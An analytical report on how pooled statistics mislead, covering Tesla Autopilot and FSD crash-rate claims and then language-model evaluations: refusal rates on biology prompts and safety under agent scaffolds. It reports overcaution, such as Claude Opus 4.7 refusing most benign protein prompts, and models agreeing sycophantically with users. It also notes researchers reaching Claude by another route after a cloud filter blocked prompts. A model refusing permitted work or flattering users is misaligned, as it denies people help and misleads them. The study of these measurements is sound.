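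Goodall concluded that this comparison was impossible because nobody outside Tesla knew exactly which crashes it counted. Per 100 million miles, the filmed drivers had 27 airbag crashes, 257 severe crashes, and 668 crashes once police-reportable ones are included. Tesla's rate for manual driving with active safety features averaged about 49. A Tesla driver therefore looks nearly twice as dangerous as the public when compared with the airbag count, but almost fourteen times as safe when compared with the count that includes police-reportable crashes.

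### The categories Tesla merged

Until early 2021, Tesla reported separate crash rates for Autopilot, manual driving with active safety features, and manual driving without them. Then it merged the two manual categories. In January 2023 it applied the new categories to all its past reports and also changed many of the old figures. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the revised figures with the originals, which he recovered from his earlier work and the Internet Archive.

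Tesla explained in a footnote that it had found crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicated mileage. The corrections lowered Autopilot's crash rate by 3.6 percent on average, but the changes for individual quarters ranged from −10.8 to +12.7 percent.

The manual figures are harder to explain. These are the averages for the eleven quarters that have all three original categories, in crashes per 100 million miles:

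| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 48.7 | merged |
| Manual, without active safety features | 69.7 | merged |
| Manual, all | not published | 71.3 |

The merged rate, 71.3, is higher than both of the rates it should fall between. The same is true in seven of the eleven individual quarters. So Tesla must have changed which crashes or miles it counted, as well as merging the two categories. In the second quarter of 2020, the merged rate falls between the other two, and the weights imply that people drove about six times as many miles without active safety features as with them.

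Goodall finds that surprising, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive in a Tesla. When researchers checked cars of various makes that came in for service, 93 percent of 659 crash-prevention systems were on. The "without" rates also varied more from quarter to quarter, as one would expect if they were based on fewer miles. Goodall considers whether Tesla counted a mile as "with" only when every feature was running. But one feature works only below 10 miles per hour and another only above 40, so no miles would have qualified. Tesla might have used some intermediate threshold, or left data out. Goodall does not choose between these explanations and asks for clarification.

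Before the revision, the headline comparison showed a reported crash rate 43 percent lower with Autopilot than with manual driving in a Tesla that had its safety features on. Afterwards, the only comparison left showed a rate 62 percent lower, although nothing about the driving had changed. Neither figure involves a reversal. The revision also removed the category that Goodall's road adjustment had used.

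Tesla published one partial split by road type in these years. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) cites the company's Impact Report, which gives 0.18 accidents per million miles with Autopilot, mostly on highways, and 0.31 with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on other roads. FSD is Tesla's more capable system, which also handles city streets but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla compared both figures with a US average of 1.53 for all roads. Because highways have fewer accidents per mile than other roads, this comparison overstates Autopilot's advantage and, if anything, understates FSD's.

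### The safety page of November 2025

In November 2025 Tesla introduced a new safety page that covers FSD without Autopilot and separates highways from other roads. Its terms are also clearer. A "major collision" is one in which an airbag or another one-shot restraint deploys, and it counts against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, in a French magazine about the company, gives the figures as they stood on 27 October 2026, for North America over the previous twelve months:

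| | Miles per major collision | Multiple of the US average |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 9.1 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.1 |
| Manual, without them (cars from before 2014) | 845,915 | 1.3 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 | 1 |

The FSD figure is based on 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles. These rates still pool all roads, which increased FSD's apparent lead in the first edition of the page. There, Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average overall, and five times fewer off the highway. For highways, *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) quotes 8.9 million miles per major collision for FSD and 1.5 million for the US average, a factor of 5.9. FSD led both on and off the highway in Tesla's data, but its highway-heavy mix of miles made the pooled factor larger than the factor on either type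 of road.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 percent in the November 2025 report to 42 percent in the October 2026 report. At the 2025 rates discussed below, that shift alone would raise the pooled crash rate by about 7 percent. Instead, the rate fell from one major collision per 5.3 million miles, in an earlier edition of the page described in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, to one per 6.0 million. The later figure therefore probably understates any improvement. Motorhead concludes that safety worsened over the same year, largely from crash counts filed with NHTSA, which don't include mileage.

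### The trouble with the US average

The factor of nine depends on the bottom row of the table, which is the weakest. A Reuters investigation published in May 2026, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but takes the US average from crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Airbags don't deploy in many of those crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both, with the earlier figures that combined FSD and Autopilot. The claimed factor of ten fell to about three. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

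Tesla considered three federal databases and chose the one that samples crashes with at least one towed passenger vehicle, because these are the closest in severity to an airbag deployment. Of the other two, one covers only fatal crashes and the other consists mostly of minor ones (71.7 percent involve damage to property only). This is a fair reason to choose the database, but it also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used a closer match. Tesla's calculation also counts every vehicle in the sampled crashes, including any that drove away.

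Benedetti's correction would reduce FSD's factor in the October 2026 table from nine to about three. It would also give a manually driven Tesla with modern safety features roughly the same crash rate as the average American vehicle, and Teslas from before 2014 a far higher one. The first of these results fits the view of Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that Teslas' insurance record for injuries is lacklustre. The result for the older Teslas is harder to believe. Perhaps the correction goes somewhat too far, because the federal sample includes only crashes that police recorded, while Tesla's cars report their own. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

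The age of the cars biases the comparison in Tesla's favour. According to Carrier Management, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most manufacturers have added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years between. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

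In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these points in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The letter relies on the Reuters report and on Koopman, so it adds political weight but little new evidence. The senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure on purpose, since it already had the airbag data. Having those data gave Tesla a better option, but that doesn't establish why Tesla didn't use it.

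Koopman's best-known objection concerns the highway baseline. Tesla says only that it classifies roads by features such as map data, lane count and controlled access. In Pennsylvania, state highways without controlled access have 6.5 times the death rate per mile of the state's turnpike. If FSD drove mainly on interstates while the comparison group also drove on fast rural roads, the "highway" comparison would be confounded by road type, just as the pooled one was. Koopman also tries to show that the baseline is off by comparing it with NHTSA's figures. Tesla's US baseline has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, whereas NHTSA's figures give rural roads 1.9 times the fatality rate of urban ones. He multiplies the two ratios and reports a discrepancy of 5.7.

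This calculation does not work because it equates rural roads with highways and deaths with airbag deployments. A fast road can easily have fewer crashes but more deaths than a slow one. The objection that the definition is vague does not depend on this calculation.

A more serious weakness is that nobody measured the highway baseline. The federal data do not divide crashes by road type the way Tesla does, so Tesla took the ratio of highway to other crashes in its own manually driven fleet and applied it to the US average. The "US average" for highways is therefore Tesla's manual highway rate multiplied by a constant, about 3.3 in the November 2025 figures. Comparing FSD with this baseline repeats the comparison with manually driven Teslas, multiplied by that constant, and gives no information about American highways.

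### Tesla against Tesla

The remaining comparison is within Tesla's own fleet, between FSD and manual driving with active safety features. Tesla calls this the most direct and statistically valid comparison, with some justification, because the same sensors record crashes in both groups, the definition of a crash is identical, and the count doesn't depend on whether police filed a report or a car was towed. In the October 2026 figures, cars using FSD travel three times as far between major collisions as manually driven cars with active safety features.

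The best public comparison comes from Tesla's campaign for approval in Europe. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports a Reuters review that found Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators self-published figures that researchers consider misleading. But Tesla's *Article 39*, the online dashboard that supports its application, is far more detailed than the safety page. It splits North American collisions by four classes of road and gives the counts and the miles. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The table shows major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025, with the last row calculated from the counts.

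| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate, with active safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | | | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

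FSD has a lower crash rate than manual driving on every type of road as well as overall, so there is no reversal. Adjusted to the manual drivers' mix of roads, FSD's rate is 0.262, which is 48 percent below theirs, compared with 61 percent before the adjustment. The correction is much smaller than in Goodall's study because people now use FSD on all kinds of road. The remaining difference is also much larger than the 10 percent in that study, and it does not depend on a ratio taken from another source.

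In the table, manually driven Teslas had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, whereas Goodall assumed that crashes were twice as frequent. With 3.5 in his formula, the old Autopilot's estimated crash rate would be about a third higher than that of manual driving. The two sources define both highways and crashes differently, so this doesn't prove that Autopilot did harm, but it is another reason to treat his 10 percent as a rough estimate.

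Pooling also understated an improvement in the dashboard's data. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions on all roads fell by about 20 percent, from 0.251 to 0.200, while its highway share dropped from 68 to 63 percent. With the 2024 mix of roads held fixed, the rate would have fallen by about 26 percent. The improvement came entirely from roads other than highways, where the rates dropped by 40 percent or more, although only the change on urban collectors was statistically significant. The highway rate rose by 17 percent, but chance can explain that, as there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024.

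### What the road classes leave out

Tesla says it cannot control across its fleet for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, or the complexity of the situation, such as merges in heavy traffic or construction zones. It says readers should not take the comparisons as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Koopman's phrase "easy miles" refers to roughly the same factors. When a driver takes over in sun glare or before a messy junction, a dangerous stretch of road counts as manual driving instead of FSD, which improves the FSD rate and worsens the manual one. Splitting the data by road class cannot correct for this, and how much of the 48 percent it explains is unknown.

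The cars also differ, because the dashboard's FSD figures include only vehicles with Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's on-board computer. It mentions no such limit for the manual group, which apparently includes every Tesla with active safety features, some of them a decade old. Tesla could remove most of this problem by comparing the same Hardware 4 cars with FSD on and off. People who pay for FSD may also differ from those who don't in age, income or where they live, and comparing the same owners with and without the system would help correct for that. Because a human supervises FSD at all times, the figures describe the system and its driver together and cannot show how the software would perform alone.

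Other objections matter less when comparing FSD with manual driving within Tesla's fleet. Senator Markey's office and Koopman both criticise the five-second window, because NHTSA's reporting rules use thirty seconds. A longer window would move some crashes from the manual column to FSD, but it would have to nearly double FSD's count of 382 to erase the 48 percent difference, which seems unlikely. Koopman also notes that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, and says he knows of several fatal cases. This makes Tesla's totals too low in both columns, so it distorts the comparison with the US average more than the one between FSD and manual driving, unless FSD's crashes tend to be more violent.

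Koopman said in November 2025 that one can conclude "nothing useful" about the safety of FSD from the safety page, and that a fair comparison might or might not show it to be more dangerous. That still seems right for the comparison with the average American car. The dashboard makes it harder to conclude nothing from comparisons between Teslas, because unmeasured differences would now have to explain a halving of the crash rate on roads of the same class. They might, since Goodall's adjustment for a single variable removed three-quarters of a gap nearly as large.

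The European evidence on the dashboard is weaker than it appears. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. At their North American rate, manually driven Teslas would have about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so a record without one was likely whether or not FSD is safer than manual driving. Tests on fixed routes in six cities do record weather and time of day, but Tesla itself describes them as structured validation and no substitute for fleet data.

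Customer data from Europe began to arrive in the summer of 2026. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Tesla's claim that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving in five EU countries. On highways the factor was 8.5, with no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres. Tesla must have used some estimate to get 8.5, since dividing by zero collisions cannot produce it. On other roads the factor was 2.8, with six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres. Highways made up nearly two-thirds of the distance, which raised the overall figure considerably. A regulator deciding about city streets should start from 2.8, but with only six collisions, chance alone would allow anything from about 1.3 to 7.5.

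Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already compares its cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The senators want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and crash severity, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA currently collects crash reports from all of them but does not require them to report mileage.

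## Refusal rates on biology questions, pooled and split by risk

Unlike a pooled crash rate, which counts only bad outcomes, a pooled refusal rate combines correct refusals with mistaken ones. A language model is right to refuse to help someone make a virus more contagious, but wrong to refuse to help a student with an ordinary human protein. The pooled rate counts both refusals the same way, so it rises whether the model gets better at recognizing dangerous requests or turns away more harmless ones.

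A higher refusal rate looks like greater safety because people associate refusing with caution and the rate leaves out how wrong refusals harm users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a language model's refusal rates on risky biology requests and says that a high rate does not measure the harm of refusing legitimate ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists its results for harmful and benign requests under separate headings.

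### RefusalBench and Youden's J

*RefusalBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, measures refusals at three levels of risk. Its 141 prompts ask for help with protein research and form 47 matched triples. The prompts in a triple share the same task and wording and differ only in the biological target. The benign version concerns an ordinary protein, the dual-use version concerns a target that is on an official list of dangerous agents or requires a high-security laboratory, and the borderline version lies in between. Models also refuse some kinds of task more than others, so without this matching, a difference in refusals might have reflected the task instead of the risk, for example if the dual-use prompts had asked for designs and the benign ones for explanations.

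The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, which gave 235 answers per model in each tier. A panel of other language models classified the answers. Because the tiers are the same size, a model's overall refusal rate is the simple average of its three tier rates. Every model faced the same mix of prompts, so no reversal can occur between two models. The overall rate still misleads, because a high rate is good in one tier and bad in another.

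Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, subtracts the bad refusals from the good ones:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 percent of dual-use prompts and 3.0 percent of benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. J is zero for a model that refuses every prompt or none, and it reaches its maximum of 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one. A model with a J of 1 would have an overall refusal rate between 33 and 67 percent, depending on how many borderline prompts it refused. An overall rate above 67 percent on this benchmark therefore always includes some refusals of benign prompts.

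These are the seven models with the highest overall rates, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came tenth.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
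| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 74.6% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |

Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, has the highest overall refusal rate of all 19 models but a J close to zero, because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. On dual-use prompts alone, it ranks fifth, behind all four Claude models. Grok has the highest J but ranks seventh in overall refusals. Ranking the models by overall rate puts Kimi well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus refused more of the dual-use prompts and far fewer of the benign ones.

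The refusal rate a company reports from its live service also depends on the mix of requests users send, because the set of prompts isn't fixed. If Grok's users sent only benign and dual-use requests, and the dual-use share rose from 1 to 10 percent, Grok's pooled refusal rate would rise from 3.8 to 10.9 percent at the rates in the table.

### Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

The pooled refusal rate barely changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, then rose by 16 percentage points in 4.7, from 75.0 to 90.9 percent. J fell by 65 percent over the same step. About nine-tenths of the rise in the pooled rate came from the benign tier, where the refusal rate more than doubled, and the rest came from the borderline tier. The dual-use rate stayed at 100 percent in all three versions. This is not a reversal, because no tier moved in the opposite direction from the pooled rate.

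The change is too one-sided to be chance. If a prompt counts as refused when the model declined it in at least three of the five trials, 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 answered, and 4.6 refused none that 4.7 answered. Of the 23, 21 were benign.

But a rate already at 100 percent cannot rise, so the dual-use tier could not have shown an improvement. Version 4.7 may be better at catching disguised requests or at resisting users who try to trick it, but RefusalBench did not test either ability.

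The benign rate is also an average over very different tasks. The four Claude models together refused 10 percent of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 84 percent of those about designing enzymes, and all of those about making a protein more stable. Claude's J would have been much better on a benchmark with more structure-prediction questions. Opus 4.7's rate of 76.6 percent therefore applies to this selection of protein tasks, not to biology questions in general.

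These figures also may not measure a model's own judgement. Of the 2,223 Claude refusals, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code, and the researchers think a filter around the model probably produced them. *Add Claude Opus 4.8 (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)* (VibeCodingScientist, 2026), a note in the project's code, reports that Amazon's cloud service blocks all protein-engineering prompts to Claude, even those about harmless human proteins. The researchers therefore reached Claude by another route. The same model would have had a different refusal rate through Amazon's service.

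The same note gives the results for the next version, Opus 4.8. It refused 57 percent of benign prompts, 93 percent of borderline ones and again 100 percent of dual-use ones. Its overall rate on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard is 83 percent, down from 91. An overseer who took the overall rate as a safety score would conclude that Claude got safer with 4.7 and more dangerous with 4.8, when its handling of the dual-use prompts never changed. (Two of the three judges were new for 4.8, but Claude's refusals mostly arrive as blocked responses that need no judge, so this probably matters little.)

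### What counts as a refusal

The paper defines a strict refusal in two ways. In the methods section, it is a direct refusal or a non-response, meaning an empty, cut-off or irrelevant answer. In the main results, it is a direct or indirect refusal, where an indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a tamer version of it. Strict refusal rates range across models from 0.6 to 94.9 percent under the first definition and from 0.1 to 94.6 percent under the second.

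Grok and the Claude models, which are at the extremes, have the same dual-use refusal rate under both definitions of refusal. The definition matters more for models in the middle. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1 percent of dual-use prompts if indirect refusals count, and 31.0 percent if non-responses count instead. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two figures are 17.0 and 9.0 percent.

In a follow-up test on 36 of the prompts, counting non-responses as refusals reversed the apparent effect of an instruction. The researchers varied the instructions that a model received before each prompt, and one of the judges wrongly labelled many long technical answers as non-responses. With non-responses counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 refused 93.3 percent of prompts when it had no instructions and 77.2 percent when told to refuse if in doubt. With non-responses left out, the rates were 15.0 and 31.1 percent, so the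 instruction increased refusals, as expected.

Any yes-or-no count also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered only 16 percent of dual-use prompts, about the same share as Grok. Grok refused most of the rest, while Gemini gave partial answers with caveats to 64 percent. The researchers did not check how much useful information those partial answers contained, so they might include nearly everything the user asked for or almost nothing useful. Gemini's low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that it is dangerous.

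### Whether a dual-use request should be refused

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. But prompts in that tier keep the context of legitimate research, and people who develop vaccines or diagnostic tests have to work with dangerous organisms. So some of the refusals that raise a model's J may well be mistakes.

The researchers also wrote a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. These ask for practical help towards a harmful goal and mention no medical or defensive purpose. All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused all 15 in all five trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times out of 75. Claude's many refusals of benign prompts therefore don't mask failures to refuse the clearest cases, and Grok's low overall refusal rate doesn't come from answering them. Because seven models refused every time, the set can't rank them.

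The leaderboard uses a second version of J, which replaces the dual-use refusal rate with the refusal rate on these 15 prompts. Among the original 19 models, this moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth place to second and raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92. Grok stays first. The choice between the two versions depends on whether a model should refuse legitimate-looking work on dangerous organisms, and the data can't settle that. The fall from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is the same in both versions, because both models refused every prompt in both sets.

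J also gives equal weight to missing a dual-use request and wrongly refusing a benign one. Grok failed to refuse 18.3 percent of dual-use prompts, while Claude refused them all. Opus 4.6 beats Grok if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and even Opus 4.7 does if it is more than about four times as bad. Anyone worried about an engineered pandemic would set the ratio far higher than four. In ordinary use, though, harmless requests greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If one request in a hundred were dual-use and the rest benign, a miss would have to be about 400 times as bad as a wrong refusal for Opus 4.7 to beat Grok. Grok therefore ranks first partly because J weights the two errors equally and the prompt set is balanced.

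Even a perfect score on openly worded requests may be a poor predictor of performance on concealed ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test in which models often refused routine tasks that contained suspicious words but missed many hazards hidden in the material, for example in a protein structure file.

### A second benchmark disagrees about Kimi

RefusalBench is a preprint by researchers at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds AI research tools. (On Product Hunt, a site for launching products, someone with the same name as one of the researchers presents BIOS, an AI system for scientific research.) Needless refusals interrupt such tools, so the company has an interest in showing that models refuse too much. Independent evidence would therefore be useful, though the researchers published their code and data, except for the text of the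 15 most dangerous prompts.

The best comparison comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study from SecureBio, an organization mainly concerned with the misuse of biology. It tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by specialists. Of these, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 concern dual-use research, and 144 are benign, including some borderline ones. *BioTIER* reports the refusal rate on the first two groups separately from the answer rate on the third.

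SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* supports the finding about Opus 4.7. The model refused 95.5 percent of the risky prompts, barely more than the 94.1 percent for Opus 4.6, but it answered only 78.7 percent of the benign ones. Most other Claude models with strong safeguards answered between 86 and 90 percent of the benign prompts. This loss of benign answers is much smaller than in RefusalBench. The wrong refusals clustered around topics next to dangerous ones, and the paper describes them as errors of judgement at the edge of risk.

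BioTIER, however, did not reproduce the Kimi result. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30 percent of BioTIER's risky prompts and answered about 98 percent or more of the benign ones, whereas in RefusalBench it refused more than 90 percent in every tier. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since RefusalBench asks for protein engineering and BioTIER covers biology much more broadly. GPT-5.5's results also differed on benign prompts, with 58 percent refused in one test and about 2 percent or less in the other. But the task seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in Kimi's refusals of risky prompts, and the two teams may have reached Kimi through services with different filters. The contrast between Kimi's overall rate and its J still illustrates how pooling misleads, but it is poor evidence of how Kimi behaves elsewhere.

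Grok's lead is also uncertain. On BioTIER in May 2026, its J (the rate of right refusals minus the rate of wrong ones) was roughly 0.76 to 0.78, slightly above Opus 4.7 at 0.74 but below Opus 4.6 at 0.80 or more. By July, Grok's refusal rate on risky prompts had fallen from 80 to 68 percent, which would put it behind both.

BioTIER's risky prompts have the same ambiguity as RefusalBench's dual-use tier. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse the catastrophic prompts for nearly everyone but answer the dual-use research prompts for verified scientists, so a report should keep the two groups separate. Beam refused 62.9 percent of the catastrophic prompts and 67.3 percent of the dual-use research prompts, so it was slightly stricter with the group that has more legitimate uses. The pooled rate of about 64.5 percent hides this difference.

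A rise in the pooled rate can also be a real improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's risky prompts rose from 45.5 percent to 73.5 percent between May and July, while the share of benign prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. Its pooled refusal rate over all 542 prompts rose by about 20 points, almost entirely because of the risky prompts. Opus 4.7 added a similar 16 points to the pooled rate in RefusalBench, but mostly by refusing harmless requests.

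## Two model evaluations in which the average hid opposite changes

In two studies from 2026, parts of the data moved in opposite directions, unlike on RefusalBench, where no tier's refusal rate fell when Claude Opus 4.7's pooled rate rose. One study tested whether models stay safe inside larger software systems, and the other tested whether training a model against gender bias affects its other biases.

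### Sycophancy under three scaffolds

Companies often run a language model inside a scaffold, software that splits up a task, calls the model several times or has it review its own work. Most safety tests send each question straight to the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models both ways. Each model received 2,617 questions from four safety tests, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds, which produced 62,808 records. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the results.

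One of the tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. It has 500 multiple-choice opinion questions, each from a user who signals a view. The table shows how often each model chose an answer that went against that view.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce (points) | Multi-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50.2% | 47.2% |
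| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 45.5% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 | 36.0% | 34.1% |

These figures come from the paper's revision of October 2026. Gringras had earlier reported in a forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that all three scaffolds improved the average by 2.1 to 2.5 points. He later removed 2,000 sycophancy records labelled Gemini 3 Pro, because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. After some smaller exclusions, 60,112 records remain. The improvement is now 0.3 points for ReAct, 2.1 for multi-agent and 0.4 for map-reduce, and only the multi-agent figure is statistically significant. By subtraction, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have improved by roughly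 10 to 13 points under ReAct and map-reduce, so most of the original average gain under those two scaffolds came from this one mislabelled model.

The figures for Opus and Llama 4 did not change in the revision. Their shifts of 17 and 19 points on 500 questions are far too large to be due to chance, though the map-reduce changes for the other three models could be. Opus's fall may be somewhat overstated because Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe. The scoring program could not read 5.7 percent of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce, compared with 0.3 percent of its direct ones. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's fall across the three multiple-choice tests from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

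### Why cancellation is not a reversal

The pooled rate barely moved under map-reduce because a large fall and a large rise cancelled out. In a reversal, all the strata move in one direction, but a change in the mix of strata moves the pooled rate in the other. The strata here are the models, and each received the same questions with and without the scaffold, so the mix stayed practically fixed and a reversal was impossible.

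The two problems also need different remedies. A standardised rate corrects a reversal by fixing the mix, but it can't correct a cancellation because the answer then depends on which mix the analyst fixes. Suppose a company used only Opus and Llama 4. At the rates in the table, map-reduce would reduce sycophancy overall if Opus handled less than about 53 percent of the questions, and increase it if Opus handled more. Someone who oversees a system built on Opus alone would need the Opus row, since neither overall result would help them.

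Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single rate. On a control test of factual questions about AI, map-reduce switched 30.9 percent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

Gringras looked for the cause of the sycophancy split in the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves under map-reduce. Sycophancy was 6.2 points higher than with direct questions when these smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and 4.3 points lower when they did not. Opus carried such details over in about half of its cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter, which fits the direction of their changes. But the models write these questions only because of the scaffold, so the grouping is a result of the change being studied. Splitting on such a variable goes against Pearl's rule, and Gringras does not treat the pattern as proof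 of a cause.

### Opposite changes across the four tests

Gringras also pooled all four tests into one safety score. The tests cover sycophancy, social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). The table gives the change from direct questioning in percentage points. The rows for single tests include only questions with a valid result in both conditions, so they can differ slightly from the rates above.

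| Test | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting data, Gringras decided to call a scaffold equivalent to direct questioning if their pooled scores were within 2 points of each other. The multi-agent scaffold qualified despite lowering the BBQ score by 7.6 points, because gains on two other tests offset most of the loss. A formal equivalence test of a pooled score therefore gives little information about the scores that make it up, and the forum post calls this equivalence misleading.

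Map-reduce has a different problem. When a model splits a multiple-choice question into smaller ones, it usually leaves out the answer options. In a trace of 150 cases, half of the original inputs contained options, but at most 4 percent of the smaller questions did. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models he tested recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. So part of the 7.3-point fall probably comes from the missing options rather than from the model becoming less safe. The post had gone further and called the scaffold result "actually a format finding", but in the revised paper Gringras says his comparisons can't separate the effect of the format from that of the reasoning.

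### Answer format and model rankings

The missing options led Gringras to test the answer format directly by having five models answer the same questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. In the forum post, the share of unbiased answers on BBQ rose from 83.0 percent with options to 99.2 percent without them. The revised paper changes the first figure to 94.3 percent, which reduces the gap from 16.2 points to 4.8, without explaining the correction. Sycophancy has the largest gap in both versions, from 33.7 to 53.3 percent.

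A program scored the multiple-choice answers by matching letters, but a language model judged the free answers, so a lenient judge could have produced some of the gap. Gringras originally argued against this explanation with two control tests. Free answers scored 9.2 points lower than multiple-choice answers on general knowledge questions, and there was almost no difference on factual questions about AI. The general knowledge test suggests that the judge was not lenient everywhere, but each test had its own scoring instructions. The AI test has only ten questions, and its margin of error runs from −16 to +15 points. In the revised paper, Gringras accepts that neither control settles whether leniency contributed to the gap.

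The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. With answer options, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1 to 42.1 percent, and without them Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 percent. But this comparison used only 70 questions, and Opus was ahead on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.2's lead may be due to the choice of questions or to chance.

The post also claims that model rankings "reverse completely" between tests, which is too strong, because Opus appears to lead on all four tests under direct questioning. The rankings below it do change a lot. Llama 4 came last on sycophancy and on a 300-question sample of TruthfulQA, but it came second to Opus on the refusal test, with a score of about 82 percent calculated from the paper's rates. GPT-5.2 came last on that test with about 55 percent, mostly because it refused too many harmless requests.

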